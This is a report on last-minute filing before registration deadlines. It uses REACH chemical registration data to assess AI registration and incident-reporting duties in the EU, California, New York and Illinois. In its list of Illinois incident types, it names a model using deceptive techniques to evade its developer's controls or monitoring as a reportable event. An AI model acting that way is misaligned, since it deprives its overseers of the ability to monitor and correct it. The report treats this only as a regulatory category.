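# Last-minute filing under registration deadlines, and what it predicts for AI registration and incident reporting

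## What must be registered or reported, and when

Many laws require firms to register with a regulator, or to file data about their products, by a date known in advance, and firms tend to file close to that date. Deadline bunching is a higher rate of filing shortly before a legal deadline than earlier in the filing period. The best-documented case is REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, under which companies registered thousands of substances in three rounds ending in 2010, 2013 and 2018. The EU and three US states have since written registration and reporting duties for developers of artificial intelligence. No study appears to have measured whether AI developers will rush in the same way, or whether rushing would make their filings worse. Any answer must be inferred from other registers, and how far the inference holds depends on what the AI laws require and when.

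New York is the most immediate case. On 10 November 2026 the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened an online portal where the largest AI developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That gives them 52 days. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the firms that must register, although the law itself names no company. A shared deadline and a penalty for missing it seem likely to produce a last-minute rush, but the number of firms and the contents of the form also matter,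 and New York differs greatly from REACH on both.

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) entered into force in June 2007. Its central rule is that a substance without a registration may not be sold. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year in the EU must register it with the European Chemicals Agency by submitting a dossier of data on its properties, hazards and uses. The larger the tonnage, the more test data the dossier must contain. Because industry was already selling tens of thousands of substances, the law staggered the deadlines. Firms handling 1,000 tonnes or more a year had until 30 November 2010, as did firms handling smaller amounts of some of the most hazardous substances. Firms handling 100 tonnes or more had until 31 May 2013, and those handling one tonne or more had until 31 May 2018. To get this extra time,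 a firm had to pre-register, in most cases between June and December 2008. Makers of new substances had to register before starting production.

### Three kinds of time limit

A *calendar deadline* is one date that applies to every firm covered, such as 30 November 2010 under REACH or 1 January 2027 in New York. Firms that delay therefore file at about the same time.

A *transition period* gives products already on the market extra time before a rule applies to them. Some transition periods end on a set date, which becomes a calendar deadline for all the older products. The REACH rounds came about this way. Other transition periods never end. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, contains both kinds. Providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text, and that were on the market before 2 August 2026, had until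 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. Most older high-risk systems stay outside the Act's rules unless their design changes significantly.

An *event-triggered clock* starts when something happens to one firm. For instance, a firm may have 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it. Incidents happen to different firms at different times, so their filings have no common deadline to cluster around. A firm can still use nearly all of its 72 hours, but this would not produce a wave of filings at the regulator.

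A few duties fit none of the three exactly because they are due before a product launch, so the firm sets its own deadline when it picks the launch date.

### The duties in force or on the way

The American laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The EU's AI Act has two separate categories. A *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* is one of the most capable general models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A *high-risk system* is an AI system for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or a safety component of a product that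 already needs outside certification, such as a medical device (Annex I). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act with the July changes marked.

| Law | Who files | What they file | Kind of time limit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Notification to the European Commission | Event-triggered clock: two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider knows that it will | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
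| EU AI Act, Article 49 | Provider of an Annex III high-risk system | Entry in the EU database | Before launch, in practice from 2 December 2027; transition period for older systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Information on serious incidents and corrective measures | Event-triggered clock: "without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
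| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident report | Event-triggered clock: 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | National rules; €15 million or 3% where the EU's AI Office supervises |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | Event-triggered clock: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
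| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement (registration) | Calendar deadline: 1 January 2027, then renewal every two years | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | Event-triggered clock: 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Disclosure statement | Calendar deadline: 1 January 2027, then yearly renewal | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
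| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident report | Event-triggered clock: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule that the developer sets | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

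The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer plans its computing budget well ahead of a large training run, so it may know that a model will pass 10^25 operations long before training ends. The two-week notification period starts when it knows this. The notification must contain the information that shows the threshold has been met, and the provider can add arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power.

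The dates for high-risk systems have changed. Most of the rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the core requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were behind schedule. Under the amending regulation, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products.

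Article 49, which requires registration, is in Section 5, and the amendment did not change the date from which Section 5 applies. On a literal reading, the registration duty has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, and the provider obligation that carries the fine is in Section 3, both of which the amendment delayed. The sensible reading is that nobody has a high-risk system to register before 2 December 2027, and the table follows it. Incident reporting under Article 73 depends on the same classification. The 2028 date matters less for registration, since the database covers Annex III systems but not AI in Annex I products.

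Providers must also register some systems in the database that are not high-risk. This applies when a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though it is used in an Annex III area. The July amendment kept this duty and cut two items from the form, on the reasoning that public accountability still requires an entry but a shorter one is enough.

REACH gave chemicals already on the market more time but still required a dossier for each. The AI Act does nearly the reverse, exempting existing high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same design without additional obligations. A provider with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to launch early, and the resulting rush to market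 would not appear in the register.

The one exception is that providers and users of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

The Act calls a reportable event a *serious incident*, defined as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits in the table run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, sets no limit in days, but a voluntary code of practice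 sets limits of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Penalties for late incident reports on high-risk systems vary with each member state's rules, because Article 73, which requires the reports, is not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million fine. The July amendment partly closes this gap. It gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive supervision over most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in that group report incidents to the AI Office, which can impose the €15 million fine for a breach of any applicable provision, including Article 73.

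### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, came first. According to Alston & Bird, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It does not require developers to register. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and all frontier developers must report incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* puts the cap on penalties at $1 million per violation.

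New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law in most respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk describes two tiers of obligations. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports about their models and report incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York adds a registration requirement. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs, which California does not require, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

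Illinois then borrowed from both. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state after 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the closest American AI law comes to the REACH rule that unregistered substances cannot be sold. The Act sets the later date of 1 January 2028 only for the safety framework and a yearly independent audit, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as applying that date to every duty. A developer that first qualifies as large after the audit rule begins gets 90 days before it must hire an auditor, but the disclosure statement has no such grace period.

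The two states with registration ask for information about the company. An Illinois disclosure statement contains:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its head office and of its offices in the state;
- its owners, meaning everyone with 5% or more of a privately held company, including those who held such a stake in the previous five years, or everyone with 50% or more of a listed one;
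- three contact persons.

The Act lets the state's emergency management agency ask for more, but none of the four items concerns a model. New York also registers developers, not models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists incident reporting in Section 1422 and "large frontier developer disclosure" separately in Section 1428. A developer that releases five new models in a year has no reason to file five statements. In Illinois, it must renew its statement once a year, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information in the statement changes materially.

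Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or fails to correct false information, plus any fees it owes. Chip Dispatch's report lists fines of $1 million and $3 million beside the registration deadline, which makes the penalty for not registering look larger than it is. A full year's absence would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". New York also publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so an absence would be easy to spot. Illinois has the same daily penalty and also publishes a list.

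In Illinois, the larger penalties apply to other failures, namely missing or inadequate documents, false statements about risk, unreported incidents, skipped audits and breaches of the developer's own framework. The Act does not rule out other penalties on top of the $1,000 a day, so an attorney general might argue that an unfiled disclosure statement also counts as a missing document. That argument is untested, but if it succeeded, the maximum penalty would be much higher.

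All three states use the term *critical safety incident*, and the definition is narrower than the European one. The Illinois version has four parts:

1. unauthorized access to, or theft or modification of, a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk coming to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
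3. loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed. A thief who copied a model's weights but hurt nobody would not have caused a reportable incident under this definition.

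In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties in both the Illinois and California acts apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million must therefore report an incident but faces no civil penalty under either act if it doesn't.

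### How little of this resembles a REACH round

A REACH round set a single deadline, years ahead, for a large stock of products already on sale. Firms needed substantial money and time to prepare a dossier, and those that missed the deadline lost access to the market. Most of the AI duties have no shared deadline, because the time limits for incident reports and notifications to the Commission start when a particular event occurs.

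All New York and Illinois registrations are due on the same day, but most of the other conditions behind last-minute filing are absent. The statement calls for corporate records that a company's lawyers should already have, though identifying past owners may take some searching. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some developers have more than one such model, so even fewer companies will file. REACH registrants had two and a half years before their first deadline, whereas New York's portal is open for only 52 days, so practically every registration there will arrive "in the last weeks" whether or not companies procrastinate.

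Smaller groups of developers will share a start date in later years, because whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2027, for example, will come under the registration rule on 1 January 2028.

The closest match is the EU's deadline of 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems used by public authorities. Legislators set that date about six years ahead, in the original 2024 Act. It applies to systems already in service and brings in the full set of high-risk requirements, so registration in the database comes after lengthy testing and documentation. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems, which adds a second group of filers. The number of systems involved is unknown because nobody has yet had to register one.

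## How chemical registrations arrived under REACH

Dated counts from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), the European Commission, the French national helpdesk and the trade press are enough to reconstruct when filings arrived for pre-registration in 2008 and for the 2010 and 2018 registration rounds, but not for the 2013 round. Firms bunched their filings just before the deadline in 2008, 2010 and 2018, though less so in 2018. ECHA's forecasts of the number of filings were sometimes very accurate and sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more.

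### Pre-registration in 2008

A company could secure the later deadlines for a substance by giving only brief details of the substance and its manufacturer or importer, according to Chemistry World's *Flood of pre-registrations expected for 1 December deadline* (2008). The filing window opened on 1 June 2008 and closed at midnight on 1 December.

ECHA had received 352,641 pre-registrations by 15 September, according to Process Engineering's *REACH concern amid 350,000 pre-registrations* (2008). An ECHA news alert (2008) put the total at about 1.2 million on the morning of 14 November, and Chemistry World gave 1.8 million for 25 November. ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008) reported just over 2.2 million at the close. A week later the count had risen to 2.6 million because ECHA's computers had processed a queue of bulk files, each listing many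 substances (ECHA, *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January*, 2008).

| Period in 2008 | New pre-registrations | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 15 September | 352,641 | 107 | 3,300 |
| 15 September to 14 November | about 847,000 | 60 | 14,100 |
| 14 to 25 November | about 600,000 | 11 | 54,500 |
| 25 November to 1 December | about 800,000 | 6 | 133,000 |

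The split between the last two rows is uncertain because some of the queued files may have arrived before 25 November. Their combined total is more reliable. ECHA reported on 14 November that it was processing bulk files as they arrived, with no queue, so the files queued later must have arrived after that date. This means 1.4 million pre-registrations, or 54% of the total, arrived in the last 17 days of a 184-day window.

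The number of companies rose in the same way, so the curve was not produced by a few mass filers alone. ECHA had received entries from 9,062 companies by 15 September and from 65,655 by the close, so 86% of them made their first entry in the last 77 days.

Technical faults in ECHA's filing system, REACH-IT, caused some of the lateness. Chemistry World reported that they limited entries to 3,000 or 4,000 a week at the start. Firms that got an error in June had good reason to wait until autumn to try again, so the early counts probably understate how many were ready to file early.

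The volume far exceeded the forecasts. In June 2008, Chemistry World put the official forecast at around 200,000, and the final count was thirteen times that. ECHA's own statements imply a lower forecast. It described 2.2 million as about fifteen times what it had expected, which implies roughly 150,000, and 2.6 million as more than twenty times, which implies fewer than 130,000.

The incentives explain most of the excess. Pre-registering took little clerical work, especially per substance in a bulk file. A company that left a substance out had to stop making or importing it after 1 December until it had submitted a full dossier and paid the registration fee. Suppose an entry costs €10 in staff time and a halt in sales would cost €100,000. The company then saves money on average by pre-registering any substance with more than a one in 10,000 chance of needing it.

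Many firms were unsure which of their chemicals the law covered. Some pre-registered substances they did not sell, in case they decided to sell them later. Companies along the same supply chain each pre-registered the same substance as a precaution. ECHA reported that several companies pre-registered every existing substance. Two had done so by mid-September. The EU's inventory of existing substances has roughly 100,000 entries, so those two companies could account for more than half of the 352,641 pre-registrations at that date. The country figures fit this guess, since Germany had 141,185 pre-registrations and the United Kingdom 138,434, while the Netherlands, in third place, had 17,356.

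All this made the list less useful. It was meant to bring together companies that handled the same substance, so they could share test data and avoid repeating animal tests. A company that had entered the whole inventory would belong to a discussion group for every chemical in it, which ECHA called unmanageable. Customers were meant to check the list for substances they needed that no supplier had entered, but they could no longer find any gaps. ECHA capped bulk files at 10,000 substances unless a company obtained approval for more. The list still ended up with over 140,000 distinct items, some of which were not registrable substances, and ECHA had to postpone the final version.

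Very few pre-registrations led to a registration. Companies had submitted 88,319 registrations of all kinds by June 2018, according to CIRS's *Data Analysis of REACH Registration from 2010-2018* (2018), which restates ECHA's figures. Even if all of these had begun as pre-registrations, which they certainly did not, only 3.4% of the 2.6 million pre-registrations would have led to a registration.

### The 2010 round

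A full dossier cost far more to prepare than a pre-registration, and this time the number of filings matched ECHA's baseline forecast. Dossiers still arrived very late. About 4,000 had arrived by 10 September 2010, according to a Commission notice in European Rubber Journal's *30 November 2010* (2010). The French national helpdesk, Helpdesk REACH-CLP (2010), reported 12,047 as of 15 November. ECHA (2010) reported 24,675 by the 30 November deadline in its December newsletter.

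In the 66 days between the first two counts, 8,047 dossiers arrived, or 122 a day. The remaining 12,628, or 51% of the total, arrived in the last 15 days at 842 a day, nearly seven times as fast. A common measure of such a spike is its *excess mass*, the number of filings beyond what the ordinary rate would have produced. At 122 a day, about 1,830 dossiers would have arrived in those 15 days, so the excess mass was about 10,800, or 44% of everything filed.

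These calculations assume that the three counts measure the same thing, but they may not. The count of 24,675 covers dossiers that ECHA accepted for processing between 1 January and 30 November, after an automatic check of administrative details. It includes updates to older dossiers, and only 20,723 of the dossiers were for the November deadline. The two earlier counts are of dossiers "submitted" and could include some that ECHA's system later rejected.

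If the 12,047 were all dossiers for the deadline, they should be compared with 20,723, which puts 42% of the total in the last 15 days. If the 12,047 included rejected submissions, the late share was higher than 51%. ECHA's *General Report 2010* (2011) gives an acceptance rate of 80% for the final two months. Applying that rate to the November count leaves about 9,640 accepted dossiers and puts 61% of the total in the last 15 days. "About half" is therefore a fair summary, give or take some ten percentage points. Even if the late share was only 42%, dossiers arrived almost five times as fast in the last 15 days as in the two months before.

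ECHA observed a small peak in September, which does not show in the averages, and a steeper one in late November. It attributed the first to *lead registrants*. Companies that register the same substance normally do so jointly. The lead registrant submits the shared data, and the other members then submit their own dossiers, which rely on it. In 2010 leads submitted 12% of the dossiers and members 82%, or nearly seven member dossiers for every lead dossier.

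A member cannot file until its lead has filed, and it cannot get a registration number until the lead's dossier passes the *completeness check*. In this check, ECHA confirms that a dossier contains all the required information but does not judge whether that information is adequate. If the lead's dossier fails twice, ECHA rejects it and no member gets a number. Helpdesk REACH-CLP's *Lettre information helpdesk 154* (2018) sets out these rules as they stood before the last deadline.

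Leads therefore had good reason to file early and get an early answer. ECHA usually finishes the completeness check within three weeks. For dossiers that arrive in the last two months before a deadline, the law gives it until three months after the deadline, according to ECHA's *Registration numbers granted to 9 030 REACH 2013 registrations* (2013). In 2010 the last day to file for the faster check was 30 September, which was also the date by which the Commission encouraged leads to file. The September peak therefore looks like a small case of deadline bunching in its own right, with some firms filing two months early to get the faster check before it ended.

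The incentive brought forward only a minority of the dossiers. If leads submitted 12% of the 20,723, they submitted about 2,500, some of them after September. Members had less to gain from a quick check, because a company could stay on the market while ECHA worked through the rest if its dossier had passed the administrative check by 30 November. Some members could not have filed early anyway, because they had to wait for their leads. In its November newsletter, the helpdesk was still passing on ECHA's advice that leads should file at least 15 days before the deadline to leave their members enough time, so presumably some leads had yet to file and each was holding up several other companies.

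Five weeks later, firms faced another deadline. Under a related law on classifying and labelling chemicals, they had to notify ECHA by 3 January 2011 of how they classified their hazardous substances. This took less work than registration, and a firm could notify many substances in one spreadsheet. The French helpdesk reported a total of 820,337 notifications as of 15 November. In December ECHA expected more than two million in total, but it received over three million, nearly three quarters of them in the last seven weeks. As in 2008, the easier type of filing exceeded the forecast, although by much less.

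### The 2013 and 2018 rounds

The second round was the smallest. By 31 May 2013, 3,215 companies had submitted 9,084 dossiers, according to ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013). Another 270 dossiers for the same deadline, or 3% more, had arrived late by 10 September. ECHA began publishing weekly progress figures for the round that March, according to *Follow the REACH 2013 registration progress online* (2013). The closing totals show only the size of the round, so they are not evidence for or against bunching.

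More dated counts exist for the 2018 deadline. About 5,700 registrations had been filed two years before it (Musset, *Road to REACH 2018*, 2016). The count was around 10,000 in June 2017 (ECHA article in Chemical Industry Journal) and 12,280 on 2 November (ECHA, *Preparations for the 2018 REACH Registration deadline*, 2017). It was about 15,000 at the end of January (Viñas, *2018 registration deadline*, 2018), 16,175 with less than three months to go (SGS, *REACH E-Newsletter*, 2018), and 18,037 with less than two (French helpdesk). The final count was 33,363 dossiers from 5,435 companies (ECHA, *REACH 2018 registration statistics*, 2018).

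| Date of count | Registrations for the 2018 deadline | Share of final total | Average per day since previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2016 | about 5,700 | 17% | |
| June 2017 | about 10,000 | 30% | 11 |
| 2 November 2017 | 12,280 | 37% | 16 |
| 30 January 2018 | about 15,000 | 45% | 31 |
| Early March 2018 | 16,175 | 48% | 35 |
| Early April 2018 | 18,037 | 54% | 60 |
| 31 May 2018 | 33,363 | 100% | 270 |

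The daily averages are approximate because three of the counts have no exact date; the table assumes 15 June, 5 March and 5 April. The last average must still be at least 250, since 15,326 dossiers arrived in under two months. The November 2017 count covers only dossiers that ECHA had finished checking, whereas the final count covers everything submitted. If the April count also left out dossiers still in the queue, the share that arrived in the last eight weeks would be somewhat below 46%.

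According to an AFP report in Business Recorder in mid-May 2018, ECHA had received "some 20,000 of an estimated 30,000" registrations two weeks before the deadline. This widely reported figure counts substances registered since 2008, many of them by several companies, so the comparable final figure is about 21,550 substances, not 33,363 dossiers. It therefore does not show what happened within those eight weeks. The same report quotes Christel Musset, ECHA's head of registrations, as expecting a peak in the remaining two weeks, but the available counts do not settle whether it came.

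A smaller share of dossiers arrived in the last eight weeks before the deadline in 2018 than in 2010. The 2010 share was at least 51%, and could be as high as 71% if dossiers arrived evenly between September and mid-November. The 2018 share was 46% or less. The difference is partly because the 2018 total includes dossiers that had built up over several years, while the 2010 total starts on 1 January 2010.

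ECHA also offered the faster check again. Firms that filed by the end of March 2018 would have an answer in 21 days, while later filers might have to wait until the end of August, according to CIRS's *ECHA Announced that Completeness Check Period will be Extended from April 2018*. ECHA therefore expected a peak in March. The daily rate rose from about 35 in February to about 60 in March, far below the 270 that followed. The April count might not include a burst in the last days of March, but the incentive seems to have persuaded few firms to file early.

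### Forecasting the last round

ECHA expected up to 60,000 dossiers in 2018, but the round ended at 33,363, little more than half the forecast. The estimate came from a 2006 Commission model, and ECHA kept it largely because the model had predicted the 2010 and 2013 totals very closely. Early counts also seemed to confirm it, with filings 13% above the expected level in November 2017 and 17% above it in both January and March 2018.

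ECHA had received 16,175 dossiers by early March, 17% more than planned, which implies a plan of about 13,800. That was roughly a quarter of the total ECHA was preparing for, but the dossiers already received turned out to be nearly half of the final total. Filings were ahead of schedule and still finished far short of the forecast because ECHA had expected an even later rush than it got. A regulator that sees filings run ahead of plan could easily expect more filings in total, when firms are only filing earlier than it predicted.

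The forecast for all the rounds together was much closer, with ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reporting 88,300 dossiers against a predicted 90,000. But only about 63,000 of those came from the three rounds. The other 25,000 came from elsewhere, including almost 10,000 registrations carried over from the notification scheme for new substances that preceded REACH. The dossiers covered 21,550 substances, well short of the 30,000 forecast.

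There are two explanations for the missing dossiers. One, from ECHA and repeated by CIRS, is that companies reviewed their product ranges and dropped substances that were not worth the cost of registration. The other is that some companies broke the law. Food Packaging Forum reported that Marko Susnik, an adviser at the small-business association UEAPME, doubted that the market had changed so much since the forecast and worried that companies that should have registered had not.

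The shortfall was much greater among smaller firms. ECHA had expected them to account for up to 40% of registrations, or 24,000 out of 60,000. By the end of August they had completed 5,183. Large companies had completed 27,332, compared with an implied 36,000. This pattern fits Susnik's explanation, since small firms are more likely to be unaware of the law or unable to afford compliance. But it also fits ECHA's, since small firms have the most reason to drop a marginal product.

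ECHA's *General Report 2018* (2019) adds that nobody had reported any disruption to the market. This is also weak evidence, because customers would notice if a supplier withdrew a chemical they needed, but not if it kept selling the chemical without a registration.

Companies kept filing after the deadline. Braunschweiler (2018), in *Registration post 2018*, counted 1,300 additional submissions by 19 June, or nearly 70 a day, a higher rate than in any of the periods before April. Some may have come from firms entering the market for the first time, but the high number suggests that a fair number of companies missed the deadline.

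### How the agency coped

Before the 2008 deadline, some people feared that the filing system would fail under the load and that many companies would miss the date through no fault of their own. The Council of Ministers and the European Parliament would have had to approve an extension, because the date was in the law itself. The fears were reasonable, but the REACH rounds give only limited support to the idea that a rush of filings makes a regulator fail. ECHA came closest to failure in 2008, when its forecast was wrong. In 2010 it expected a rush, prepared for three times as many dossiers as arrived, and had little trouble.

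In mid-September 2008 about 2,000 users a day were logging in to REACH-IT. By mid-November about 8,000 were, and at busy times the servers timed out and returned error pages. Until after the deadline, ECHA switched off the search function and the menu for finding other companies with the same substance. It also suggested that firms file outside office hours. It added capacity several times, and on the last day it opened a separate web form in case the main system went down, which it did not. John Mugford of the distributor Whyte Chemicals, which had pre-registered 3,000 substances, told Chemistry World in the last week that the system had improved but was "still fairly slow".

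ECHA began preparing for the 2010 deadline in early 2009. Its baseline estimate was about 25,000 dossiers, but it made contingency plans for up to 75,000 because industry had warned there might be more. It hired 26 temporary staff and trained 75 existing employees to switch to dossier processing at short notice. It also gave companies a software tool to check their dossiers for completeness before filing, and 98% of the dossiers it checked in the final two months passed. ECHA automated most of the steps in the submission process in early October.

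ECHA needed its temporary and retrained staff to keep up with the September 2010 peak, but automation let it handle the November peak without extra help, even though far more dossiers came in. Its registration unit spent the last days before the deadline phoning companies that were having trouble with their submissions, and guided around 500 of them through the process. ECHA's newsletter called 30 November "a surprisingly quiet and calm working day".

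That is the agency's own account, in an issue that opened with congratulations, so it deserves some caution. The annual report for the same year does show delays in work that had no deadline. By the end of 2010 ECHA had published information on only 383 of the roughly 4,300 substances for which it held dossiers, and it attributed the slow progress to concentrating scarce resources on the registration deadline. It also fell behind on inquiries, the requests a firm must make to find out who else has registered a substance. More than half of the year's 1,600 inquiries arrived in the last quarter. ECHA answered 75% within 20 days, short of its 90% goal.

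In 2018, by contrast, ECHA overestimated how many dossiers would arrive. The completeness check had included a manual step since 2016, so automation could no longer absorb the whole peak, and ECHA planned enough staff to handle 60,000 dossiers in normal office hours. It expected about 100 people to work on the deadline at the busiest point and moved most of them into its conference centre. ICIS's *Europe chems ready for May REACH deadline, questions over supply chains* (2018) reported that ECHA had to hire space elsewhere for its annual meeting with industry that January. Little more than half the expected dossiers arrived, and ECHA finished the completeness checks by the legal limit of 31 August. Its main difficulty was financial, because it depends partly on registration fees and could not predict its fee income.

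An AI registry with a handful of filers is in no danger of this kind of overload, but filings that all arrive at once could still affect a small office's other work.

ECHA also had a procedure for firms that could not finish in time. In early 2010 the Commission, ECHA and six industry associations set up the Directors' Contact Group, which agreed on a short list of situations in which a diligent company might miss the deadline for reasons beyond its control. Only a few companies qualified that year. In 2018 ECHA received 672 applications and accepted 576, equal to 1.7% of the dossiers in the round. Of the accepted applications, 562 came from firms whose test data were not yet available, eight depended on a lead registrant that had not delivered, and six belonged to groups with no manufacturer or importer in the EU.

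A company using the hardship procedure still had to file by 31 May. It had to send ECHA its evidence, then submit whatever it had with a note explaining its situation, and ECHA gave it extra time for the missing parts. Companies in an unresolved dispute over data sharing could also file an incomplete dossier and stay on the market until ECHA had assessed their case. At the end of August, 477 of the hardship cases were still open, and ECHA expected to close the last by May 2019. All of those dossiers count as on time in the total of 33,363.

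## Why firms wait until the last weeks

A firm that registers two years early gets the same right to sell as one that registers on the last day, but it pays two years sooner. If legislators weaken or drop the requirement in the meantime, the firm has wasted some or all of that money. Waiting is often cheaper, so there can be a last-minute rush even if every firm plans carefully.

### The arithmetic of waiting

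Suppose that filing costs a firm an amount C, covering tests, consultants, staff time and the fee. Each month the firm can file now, at cost C, or wait a month and file then. The expected cost of waiting is

δ(1 − p)C + D

where

- δ is the monthly discount factor, or what a euro due next month is worth today;
- p is the chance that legislators lift or ease the duty during the month;
- D is the added expected loss from missing the deadline, because the firm started a month later.

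Waiting is cheaper as long as this sum is less than C. If C = €100,000, δ = 0.996 (an interest rate of about 5% a year) and p = 0.02, then δ(1 − p)C is €97,608, and waiting is cheaper if D is below about €2,390. Only €400 of that limit comes from interest, and the rest comes from the chance of relief.

D is the extra risk of being late multiplied by the loss if the firm is late. If a missed deadline would cost €1 million in lost sales, the firm should wait if another month's delay adds less than 0.24 percentage points to its risk of being late. A month's delay makes almost no difference two years before the deadline, but with two months left, one failed test could make the firm late, so it should file at once. All firms face the same date, so D rises for all of them at about the same time, which causes deadline bunching even though each firm decides separately.

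The formula slightly understates the case for waiting because it assumes that the firm will file next month, when the firm could wait again if that is still cheaper. A 2% chance of relief each month amounts to a 38% chance over two years. Partial relief also matters, since a 3% chance of a 70% cut in the cost is worth about as much as a 2% chance of repeal.

### Present bias

People also put off unpleasant tasks when delay doesn't save them anything. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) models a person who must do a task exactly once before a final date. The person discounts the future by the usual factor, δ, and multiplies all future costs and benefits by a second factor, β. If β is below 1, the person has a *present bias*, an extra preference for avoiding costs that fall today. For example, in February almost anyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April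 than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives, many would choose to wait.

A present-biased firm multiplies the whole waiting side of the comparison by β. With β = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, waiting seems cheaper until D reaches about €13,500, nearly six times the earlier limit. The firm would then accept an added risk of up to 1.35 percentage points a month.

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *naive* people, who expect not to have this bias in future, from *sophisticated* people, who know they will. Leaving aside interest, the chance of relief and the risk of being late, suppose that consultants and laboratories raise their prices as a deadline approaches.

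| Month | Cost of filing this month | Next month's cost, multiplied by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | €97,200 |
| 2 | €108,000 | €105,300 |
| 3 | €117,000 | €114,300 |
| 4 (deadline) | €127,000 | |

An unbiased firm files in month 1. A naive firm waits every month because filing next month looks cheaper and it believes it will file then, so it ends up paying €127,000. A sophisticated firm knows that if it gets to month 3, it will put the task off again. In month 2 it therefore compares €108,000 now with 0.9 × €127,000, or €114,300, and files. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove more generally that when the costs of a task are immediate, even a slight bias can severely harm naive people but harms sophisticated people only a little.

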